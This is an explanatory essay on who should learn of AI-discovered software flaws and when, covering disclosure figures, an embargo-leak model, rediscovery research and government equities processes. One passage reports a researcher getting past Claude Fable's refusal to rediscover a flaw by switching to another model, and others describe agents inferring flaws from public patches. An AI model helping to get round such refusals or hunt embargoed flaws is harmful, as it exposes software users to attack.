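# Deciding who learns about dangerous AI-discovered flaws, and when

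## What has to be decided when an AI system finds a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software, hardware or a cryptographic method that an attacker could use, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. A working method or program for using one is called an exploit. Nearly all large programs contain vulnerabilities. For decades specialists found them slowly, by reading code or by feeding a program malformed input until it crashed. AI systems now find serious flaws faster than the people responsible can repair them. Whoever holds such a finding, often a company that has run its model on other people's code, must decide who should learn of the flaw while it is still dangerous. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, which means first privately telling the people who can fix the flaw, then publishing it on an agreed date or at a deadline.

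### From discovery to installation

Libharrow is an imaginary open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Its maintainers, the people who develop and repair it, are two volunteers. Three large distributors and twenty small ones build libharrow into the operating systems they ship, and several hosting companies run it on servers they rent out. Operators are the organisations and people who run the affected software and must install any fix. Many of them use old versions that nobody supports any more. The maintainers are upstream, where the code and its fixes originate, and everyone who depends on them is downstream.

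Suppose an AI model reads the code and reports that a malformed archive makes libharrow write past the end of its memory buffer. The finder, meaning the person or organisation running the model, has only a hypothesis at this point. *About this dashboard* (2026), a glossary from the AI company Anthropic, uses "candidates" for all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that a model produces before anyone has checked them. The next step is validation, in which someone reproduces the crash, works out whether an attacker could trigger it in practice, and judges how much damage would follow.

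If the flaw is real, the finder sends the maintainers a private report. Its quality matters a good deal when the maintainers are two volunteers. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers asked finders for a short description, an input that triggers the flaw, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. They complained of long machine-written submissions in which a genuine finding is hard to spot. If the finder cannot tell who is responsible for the code, or if many companies have to act together, a coordinator (a person or body such as a national response team) can manage communication among those involved. Those told about the flaw may also agree to an embargo, a promise to keep it secret until a set date.

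The maintainers now write a fix. Until they release it, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which those responsible for the product have not yet released a fix. The danger continues after release, because each distributor has to adapt the fix to the versions it ships, test it and send it out, and each operator has to install it. The libharrow operators on unsupported versions may never receive a fix. Releasing a fix for an open-source project also creates a new danger, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. An attacker can exploit the flaw at any of these stages after finding it independently, obtaining a leaked report or studying the published fix.

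A flaw usually gets two labels. One is a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-5194, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to the same vulnerability. The other is a severity score, most often from 0 to 10, which rates how much harm the flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it. Operators need more than these labels to decide what to repair first, because that also depends on whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the operator's machines. People can also disagree about severity. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

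### Four choices and two errors

The finder of the libharrow flaw has to choose whom to tell, in what order, in how much detail and by what date. The maintainers have to know because they write the upstream fix. With advance notice, large and small distributors could have updates ready on the day of release, and a hosting company could protect thousands of customers at once. That notice gives them a head start, which is the time an informed party has to prepare before the public, and so attackers, learn of the flaw. How much detail to give is a partly separate choice. A maintainer needs the malformed archive itself, whereas a hosting company might only need to know which feature to switch off for a week. But even the vaguer warning would help an attacker with a capable model a lot, because it reveals which part of which library to search.

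No combination of the four choices removes both the risk of telling too many people too early and the risk of telling too few too late. Each person who knows about the flaw may leak it, through carelessness, for money, or because an intruder is already reading their mail. If that happens before a fix exists, every operator is exposed at once. But if too few people are told, someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime (called rediscovery) and use it against people who had no warning. Distributors who weren't told in advance also can't start work until release day, when attackers start too. Adding the twenty small distributors to the list would therefore protect their users sooner, but it would make a leak more likely.

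Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older practices. Some finders kept flaws secret or told only the vendor. Vendors who didn't expect publicity had little reason to pay for a fix, and their customers could not know they were at risk. Other finders responded by publishing everything immediately, which put pressure on vendors but gave attackers the details before a fix was available. Coordinated disclosure keeps the pressure on vendors but delays publication, by convention for about 90 days, so that a fix can reach users first. It depends on whoever receives the report being able to fix the flaw in that time.

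### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148.

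Partners mostly repair their own code, and outsiders see little of that work. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and it publishes counts from those searches. The figures below cover a year of findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and come from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Stage | Count | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, most of it still unchecked |
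| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that drew a response from maintainers |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

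These numbers replace the ones from May, when the models had produced 23,019 candidates and maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. The candidate total is easy to misread because reviewers examined only about a sixth of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those, but as Cornelißen points out, we can't infer anything about the rest from that rate. The 94.2% also includes duplicates of known flaws and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. "Patched upstream" means that a fix exists, but we don't know how many operators have installed it.

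The number of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a firm that sells vulnerability data, put it at 217. Cornelißen explained that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure better measures how many flaws have been repaired. It is still only about one in eight of the reported flaws, although some of the reports are recent and patches take time.

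Anthropic says human review limits how much it can report, and it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to pass on. By May, several maintainers had told the company that they were short of capacity too, and some had asked it to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. If libharrow's two volunteers received ten such reports together and patched them one at a time at that pace, they would need twenty weeks, well beyond the usual 90 days. That assumes every report is sound, and many are not. By VulnCheck's November count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. The number of reports has led curl to give up secrecy for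 less serious flaws. Since 26 October, according to Cornelißen, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public.

Commercial vendors also face a surge in flaws to fix, but they have more staff to handle it. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Microsoft's July update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set in June.

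### How many of these flaws attackers use

Evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests that flaws found by AI systems are no more likely to be used in attacks than other flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined VulnCheck's list of flaws found by Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then checked them against VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the combined list, or 1.3%. The comparable ratio for all vulnerabilities in those six months was 1.4%.

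CyberScoop notes that Glasswing started in April and the rival programmes of Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so the half-year count covers only their first months. Garrity also warns that attacks often come months or years after publication. The count includes a flaw only once it has a public record, and by then a fix often exists. Some of the 1,047 unused flaws may be unused because disclosure worked, in which case the 1.3% is a poor guide to what would happen if a flaw leaked before its fix. VulnCheck's November review updates the July figures for Anthropic's findings alone. The number of CVE records rose from 126 to 442, and the number of flaws that attackers had used rose from one to two.

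Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers all vulnerabilities, not only those found by AI, and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026) gives the main figures in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers used an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month between January and August, up from 10.5 the year before. Half of the flaws that Google judged to be AI discoveries would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their tools, and adds that public data undercounts AI discoveries.

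These totals differ from VulnCheck's because the two sources count different flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities for the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, while Garrity counts 495 in six months. Google's total covers flaws that became public and were attacked within the period. Garrity also includes older flaws that attackers first used in 2026, and a third of his total are in website management systems, notably WordPress add-ons.

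For a finder, the timing of attacks is the more useful part of Google's analysis. Attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor rose only modestly, from eight a month to 11, although August brought 22. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public and had a fix. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and read patches, because this is easier than finding something new. They cite a flaw that Hacktron AI's agent found on its own in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more followed within seven. A small distributor of libharrow that first hears of a flaw on release day could easily need longer than that to ship the fix. Attackers have also begun to use AI before any fix exists. In May Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with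 AI. The exploit was intended for a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented.

The evidence became less reassuring during the autumn. On 3 November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It said attackers had combined automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's statement concerns attacks that use AI, not attacks on flaws that AI found, and it gives no evidence that disclosure programmes are helping attackers. None of the weaknesses involved was new, but operators who had left known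 flaws open had less time to close them. Users of unsupported libharrow versions are permanently in that position.

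## How long a flaw can be kept secret

An embargo on the libharrow flaw protects users only while the flaw stays secret. Someone who knows about it may leak it, someone else may rediscover it, or an outsider may infer it from clues such as a change to the public code, a vague warning or the date of an unscheduled release. For example, if a hosting company announces emergency maintenance on its archive servers for next Tuesday without mentioning libharrow, attackers still learn roughly where to look and how long they have.

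Telling one organisation about a flaw can mean telling a couple of dozen people. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, by the security blogger Jericho (2026), lists who might see a report at a single company: the developers who write the fix, the security team, the managers of both, and perhaps executives, lawyers and compliance staff. A finder can send the report to fewer recipients and try to keep clues out of public view. The finder can't stop others from finding the same flaw independently, but a shorter embargo gives them less time to do so.

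### A simple model

Let *t* be the length of the embargo in months, *r* the monthly rate at which outsiders rediscover the flaw, *n* the number of informed parties, and *l* the monthly rate at which each party leaks. The chance that the secret holds for *t* months is then

exp(−(*r* + *n* × *l*) × *t*)

where exp is the exponential function. Physicists use the same formula for the chance that a radioactive atom has not yet decayed. A rate of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance in any one month. The leak rates of all the parties add up, which is why *n* multiplies *l*.

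The table compares a small embargo with slow rediscovery (top row) to a large one with fast rediscovery (bottom row). The two rows between them change one input at a time. All inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real flaw.

| Rediscovery rate *r* | Parties *n* | Leak rate *l* | Secret holds for one month | Secret holds for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.002 | 97% | 91% |
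| 0.01 | 60 | 0.002 | 88% | 68% |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0.002 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.15 | 60 | 0.002 | 76% | 44% |

When rediscovery is fast, discretion can't ensure that a long embargo holds. Even if none of the sixty parties leaked, the secret would have only a 64% chance of lasting three months. But telling more people also does less damage to secrecy in this case, because the secret is already less likely to last. Going from ten parties to sixty lowers the chance of lasting three months from 91% to 68% when rediscovery is slow, but only from 60% to 44% when it is fast. The fifty extra parties also need the warning more when rediscovery is fast.

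The formula assumes that parties leak independently of one another, that leaks are independent of rediscovery, and that both rates stay constant. None of these assumptions is quite true. Twenty distributors who read the same private mailing list all depend on that list's security, so their risks of leaking are linked. Finders who run the same AI model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, and *r* may jump when a new model comes out. More recipients also usually mean a longer embargo, because everyone waits for the slowest, so *n* and *t* rise together.

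The formula also treats every outcome as equally bad. An honest second finder sends the maintainers a duplicate report, and the embargo can continue with one more member, but an attacker uses the flaw to hack people while the maintainers are still keeping it secret.

The input *l* is especially hard to estimate because, as Jericho points out, outsiders often can't tell whether a vendor broke an embargo. Researchers have had more success estimating *r*.

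### Rediscovery before AI

The most detailed evidence on privately held flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. For each exploit, they tried to find out whether anyone else had since found and published the underlying flaw.

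Ablon and Bogart estimated how long such secrets last using the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret or made public by outsiders. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too short an estimate. They borrowed methods from medical research, which has the same problem when some patients outlive a trial. They first estimated what share of the exploits remained secret at each age, then fitted a curve with a constant monthly risk, as in the formula above, to extend the estimate beyond the end of the data.

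The average lifetime was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The constant-risk curve fits those figures fairly well, but it predicts that the first quarter would take about two years to become public, so the risk was somewhat higher early on. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of a short or long life among the features they examined, including the type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was open, but their sample was small.

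An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to an *r* of about 0.012, close to the lower value in the table, but the same study also gives lower figures. If the holder of a stockpile checked it once a year and threw out whatever had become public, they would lose 5.76% of the stock in the median year. With a check every 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and with a single check covering all 14 years it was 40%. The yearly and 90-day figures imply monthly rates of about 0.005 and 0.003, so values of *r* from the same dataset range from 0.003 to 0.012, a factor of four. This is partly because a median gives little weight to the occasional bad period. A rediscovery percentage therefore means little without the interval and the method used to calculate it.

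Critics doubted that these numbers apply widely. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the dataset was small and possibly unusual. The dataset also measured how often flaws became public, whereas opponents of government secrecy worry more about a rival intelligence agency finding a flaw and keeping it secret. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted an exploit seller, whose business depended on knowing how long exploits last. He put the average shelf life nearer to one year, with a range from one month to three years, but he was speaking from experience and gave no data. A one-year average would make *r* about 0.08.

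*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined flaws that people had reported rather than kept secret. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from several vendors and types of software, 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for the Android phone system between 2016 and 2017. These are the revised figures from October 2017. A July version had given 15% to 20% within a year, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* compared with RAND's figure of roughly 6%. The gap between the studies is therefore smaller than the early coverage suggested.

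The timing of rediscovery matters more here than the total. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of all rediscovery happened in the first month after the original finder disclosed the flaw. At least 13% of Android flaws had a second finder within that month, which is an *r* of about 0.14 for the month and much less afterwards, so a constant rate fits poorly. If the pattern held generally, cutting an embargo from three months to one would avoid less than half of the rediscovery risk. Some of the early clustering may only reflect prompt fixes, though, since nobody can rediscover a flaw in the current version once it has been fixed.

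The two teams' estimates differ mainly because they studied different flaws. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws that would stay secret and remain useful to a customer. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws to report, often for a reward, so different people find the same ones. Jericho gives an example from 2009, when at least six people or teams independently reported one flaw in Microsoft Windows. The number who found it may have been higher, because anyone who used it for attacks would not have reported it. Both studies miss such finders too. A finder who wants an estimate for libharrow should consider which group it resembles. A widely used open-source library that anyone can examine with a tool is more like Chrome than like BUSBY's stockpile.

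### Several finders with the same tools

Both studies also predate AI systems that can find serious flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private and public searchers seldom found the same flaws because they wanted different ones and used different techniques. They added that even deeply buried flaws could have many finders if researchers all searched the same way. The difference in techniques is now a weaker reason to expect little overlap, because thousands of people search with the same few AI models.

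The number of searchers has grown as well. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (Willison, 2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. His project received about 20 private security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth examining.

Since May 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, have required anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. They explain in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that month that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds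 says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list…*, maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes that were already weeks old. The private list made the duplication worse because reporters could not see what others had sent.

Other projects have had similar experiences. A participant on a public mailing list for open-source security said the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, were leaning the same way as the kernel developers. Willison records that the security firms Wiz and Calif both reported the PHP flaws of August 2026.

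This evidence doesn't show what share of reports are duplicates. The kernel developers haven't published a count, and maintainers naturally remember the days when the same bug arrived three times. In the mailing-list debate, a vendor of AI tools said that it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering, so the lack of a reply proves little. He is right, but that leaves both sides without figures.

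Still, the kernel developers' experience is hard to reconcile with an *r* of 0.01. Even if a second finder took a month to appear on average, *r* would be 1, and a flaw would stay secret for three months only one time in twenty. But the kernel is one of the most heavily searched programs in the world, and these are flaws that common tools can find. An obscure library may get far less attention. A flaw that only a restricted model can find may also stay secret for longer, at least until comparable models are widely available.

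It is uncertain how much protection restricting access to a model gives. Jericho cites an experiment by the security company Aisle, which took flaws that Anthropic had announced as discoveries of Mythos, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected the best-known flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at any one time), tiny by current standards. Aisle gave the models a huge advantage by choosing the code for them, so the result is little evidence of whether they could rediscover the flaws from scratch. But it suggests that someone who knows where a flaw is may not need a powerful model to work out what it is.

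### Finding a flaw from a rumour of it

Security researchers have long read published fixes to work out the flaws behind them, even when the descriptions don't mention security. Jericho estimates that hundreds and probably thousands of people do this for open-source code. In May 2026 one of them, with no inside knowledge, worked out an embargoed Linux flaw from its public fix and published it five days before the agreed date.

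That work used to take days or weeks. A programmer on the discussion site Hacker News said he had built a tool that watches code changes and flags those that quietly repair a vulnerability. He said it works quite reliably with recent models, and that it is difficult to disguise a fix well enough to escape it.

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described how little information an agent may need to start probing for a flaw. Someone had used Claude Fable to find a flaw in an OCaml project, and Madhavapeddy received the report privately through a Slack channel. The developers then posted a proposed fix publicly for discussion. Discussion normally takes a few days, and he considered a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes, Willison reports, Madhavapeddy's website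 was receiving requests that tested for this kind of flaw. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories.

Madhavapeddy then tried to find the flaw again with his own AI agents, without giving them the details. Claude Fable refused the task, but this didn't stop him because another capable model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could therefore have attacked other sites well before a public fix existed.

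This single case shows that a rough description can be enough, but not how often it is. Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, so he could point his agents in the right direction and recognise when they had succeeded. An attacker with a garbled rumour would have to sort real findings from false ones. The probes are suggestive too, but they were only attempts, and their timing could be a coincidence because websites constantly receive automated requests that test for common weaknesses.

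A commenter on Hacker News suggested that if you told an agent about a made-up flaw in a package, it might well find a real one of the same kind anyway. In that case the rumour adds little, and the real problem is that the code is full of flaws that any agent can find. To test this, researchers could take many flaws that are already fixed, give agents the old code with a true rumour, a false rumour or none, and compare how often they find the flaw in question. Tighter secrecy during an embargo helps only if rumours make agents more likely to find the flaw.

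In the formula, a public clue adds a one-off risk to the monthly ones. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that posting a proposed fix has a 30% chance of revealing the flaw before release. The chance that the small embargo holds then falls from 91% to 64%, a bigger drop than telling fifty more parties in private would cause.

Warnings to operators carry the same risk. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, argued that a warning vague enough to be safe would be too vague to be useful. He added that outsiders can learn from behaviour alone, such as a development team suddenly changing what it works on. His view of warnings seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since operators can still act on a vague one, but the sender should assume that outsiders will start looking for the flaw that day.

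### Making the secret last for less time

Madhavapeddy proposed several changes, which a commenter on Schneier's blog summarised as private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching. With private development, maintainers write and discuss the fix where outsiders can't see it and publish it only when the release is ready. This would have removed the clue that apparently prompted the probes. However, according to the Linux kernel documentation, small closed groups are less likely to produce the best fix, because they may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely. Bachmeyer adds that maintaining secrecy can delay the fix. Private development also offers no protection once the release is out. Some projects could ship a finished program first and its source code later, but attackers can compare finished programs too.

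Faster release reduces *t*, which lowers every risk in the formula. Once a fix is ready, the kernel developers will hold it back for at most seven days, or exceptionally 14, and only to allow for testing and large-scale rollout. If a bug is already public, they release the fix immediately. In the example of the large embargo with fast rediscovery, if the fix takes two weeks to write and waits another week for release, the secret has about an 83% chance of holding, compared with 44% over three months. However, the seven-day limit doesn't cover the time it takes to write the fix, which may be most of the delay for libharrow's two volunteers.

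Administrative steps can also fall behind. Craig-Wood told Hacker News readers that GitHub, the site that hosts his code, used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. He releases his fixes without waiting and notes that the number is pending. That is the right choice, but operators who rely on CVE numbers to decide what to install may not notice that they need the update.

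A fast release only helps people who install it. Continuous updating would send each fix to operators as soon as it is ready, ideally without needing approval. Commenters on Hacker News thought that installation was a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Few organisations update within ten minutes, and many need longer than that just to run their automated tests. Some don't want automatic updates, because an attacker who takes over a supplier could use them to send malicious code to every customer. One commenter preferred flaws he knew about to updates he couldn't check. Operators have to weigh that risk against the growing speed of attacks on published fixes, and for servers exposed to the internet, the case for updating quickly has grown stronger.

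Virtual patching can protect operators who can't update yet. A filter in front of the software, often run by a company that delivers web traffic for many customers, blocks requests that would trigger the flaw. That company has to be told what to block, so another party learns about the flaw, and attackers may learn something from the filter's behaviour. The filter also works only on traffic that passes through it, so it wouldn't stop a malicious archive that reaches libharrow on a USB stick.

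The most drastic response is to give up the embargo. The vendor in the mailing-list debate objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers, while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace. That is true when the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret. The kernel developers have decided that AI-found bugs usually won't stay secret, and to limit the damage they ask reporters not to publish the input that triggers the bug. The experiments by Aisle and Madhavapeddy make it doubtful that this delays attackers much, since a public report describing the problem gives an agent far more information than a rumour does.

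Bachmeyer suggests a less sweeping rule, treating a duplicate report as a signal to drop the embargo and fix the flaw faster. Maintainers could follow it without knowing *r* in advance, and flaws that only one party has found would stay under embargo. Its weakness is that attackers who find the flaw don't report it.

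## How governments choose between keeping a flaw and having it fixed

Some finders who never report a flaw work for governments. Intelligence agencies use vulnerabilities to read foreign officials' messages, follow terrorist groups and watch other countries' hackers, and police forces use them to open locked phones. A flaw is most useful to an agency while the vendor doesn't know about it. But the country's own citizens usually run the same software, and keeping the flaw secret leaves them exposed to anyone else who finds it. An equities process is the procedure a government uses to decide whether to keep a flaw for its own use or have it fixed.

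### The American process, step by step

American agencies have followed a Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2010, at first in secret. The White House published the current rules in November 2017 in a charter titled *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under the charter, the government discloses a flaw unless it has a demonstrable and overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

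Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, finds the libharrow flaw. The agency must submit the flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means found by the government since February 2010. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor knows about it or a description is publicly available. The submission describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting it (keeping it secret). The NSA sends the submission to an executive secretariat, which the NSA runs.

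| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The secretariat alerts the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | Objectors and the submitting agency look for a compromise | Seven business days |
| Decision | The Equities Review Board considers unresolved cases | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
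| Release | The government informs the vendor, if the decision is to disclose | Seven business days where possible |
| Reconsideration | The board looks again at each flaw it has kept | Every year |

A disputed case could take 20 working days plus a wait of up to a month for a meeting, so libharrow's maintainers might hear nothing for about two months.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. Four have obvious uses for a flaw: the Department of Defense (which includes the NSA), the Department of Justice (which includes the FBI), the CIA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The other six, the departments of the Treasury, State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and the Office of Management and Budget, mostly represent people whom a secret flaw could hurt. Members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. An agency that disagrees with the result can take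 the dispute to the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers settle arguments between departments.

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups. The first and longest is defensive. For libharrow, members would ask how widely people use the library, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack would do, and whether enough users would install a fix to outweigh the harm of alerting attackers to the flaw. The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The NSA would explain which targets run libharrow, what it could learn from them and whether it has another way to access them. The third group is commercial and covers the damage to relations with industry if companies discovered that the government had known about the flaw. The fourth covers the same risk to relations with foreign allies. The charter doesn't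 assign weights to these groups, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

The board also has options between silence and full disclosure. It can pass on advice that protects users without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the vendor indirectly.

Some flaws never reach the board. The largest exemption covers flaws tied to agreements with partners or to sensitive operations, and its details are in a classified annex. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports it to the board's chair, while other members learn only the totals. An agency can therefore avoid review by accepting a seller's secrecy terms. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used, then said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing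 to submit. Another exemption speeds up disclosure by letting flaws that come from outside researchers or from responding to an attack skip the board if the government intends to disclose them quickly.

Outsiders learn very little about the results. The secretariat writes an annual report with an unclassified summary, and Congress later required the intelligence agencies to release some totals. The first release, for the 2023 fiscal year, listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which had already gone through the process in an earlier year, but gave no figure for flaws kept. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and a former director of its British counterpart also put the share above 90%, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). These percentages count trivial and catastrophic flaws equally.

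The stockpile is probably smaller than many people assume. In 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, asked an audience of hackers whether the NSA held thousands of flaws, hundreds or dozens. Fortune (2016) reported that nobody raised a hand for dozens, and Healey then argued that they were wrong. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, also denied that the government had "stockpiled in huge numbers" (IBTimes UK, *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*), though neither man could publish a count.

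### Britain's version

Britain published its process a year after the American charter. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), announced it jointly and acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018). A panel of technical experts considers a flaw first, followed by an Equity Board usually chaired by a senior NCSC official. An oversight committee under the head of the NCSC handles disputed cases. GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

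Britain, like America, discloses flaws by default. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two reasons for keeping a flaw secret: an overriding need for intelligence, or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. The process excludes flaws in software that the vendor no longer supports, on the theory that nobody would fix them. That reasoning is weaker now that users can ask an AI model to write a patch for unsupported software, such as an old version of libharrow.

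The British and American processes differ mainly in who decides. SecurityWeek described their principles as almost identical but noted that the British process names only GCHQ and the NCSC, with the NCSC's head as final arbiter. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from a group of technology companies, criticised Britain for choosing its decision-makers almost entirely from the intelligence community. Other departments attend the Equity Board when officials think it necessary, but they lack the permanent seats that the Commerce and Treasury departments have in Washington.

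Britain has better outside scrutiny than the United States. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees surveillance, sat in on a British board meeting in 2019, according to its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. Its inspectors found careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing their combined risk over time. Regulations gave this oversight a legal basis in December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Australia goes further, with an independent inspector-general who can review every decision and receives an annual report on all of them, according to the *Responsible release principles* of its signals agency, ASD. The American board has no comparable outside inspector who routinely reviews its decisions.

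### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing service. It could take over a computer over a network without the user doing anything, so a malicious program could use it to spread by itself. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

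After the NSA learned that outsiders had obtained its tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, EternalBlue, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world.

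EternalBlue is the best-known case against keeping flaws, and it rates about as badly as a flaw can on the charter's defensive questions. Nearly every organisation ran Windows, an attacker needed no help from the victim, and the damage could spread without limit. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, operators would have had five years to install the fix instead of two months, and Microsoft would still have been supporting Windows XP. However, WannaCry's victims either had not installed a fix that had been available for eight weeks or were running versions too old to receive it at first. Earlier disclosure would have reduced the number of vulnerable machines, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

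The flaw also became public through theft rather than rediscovery. A board that considers only how likely someone is to find a particular flaw will miss this risk, because a thief who breaks into the agency can take every exploit at once. British inspectors were right to ask about combined risk, because keeping one more flaw in a well-guarded store adds little to the chance of a theft but increases the damage if one happens.

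### The case for keeping some flaws

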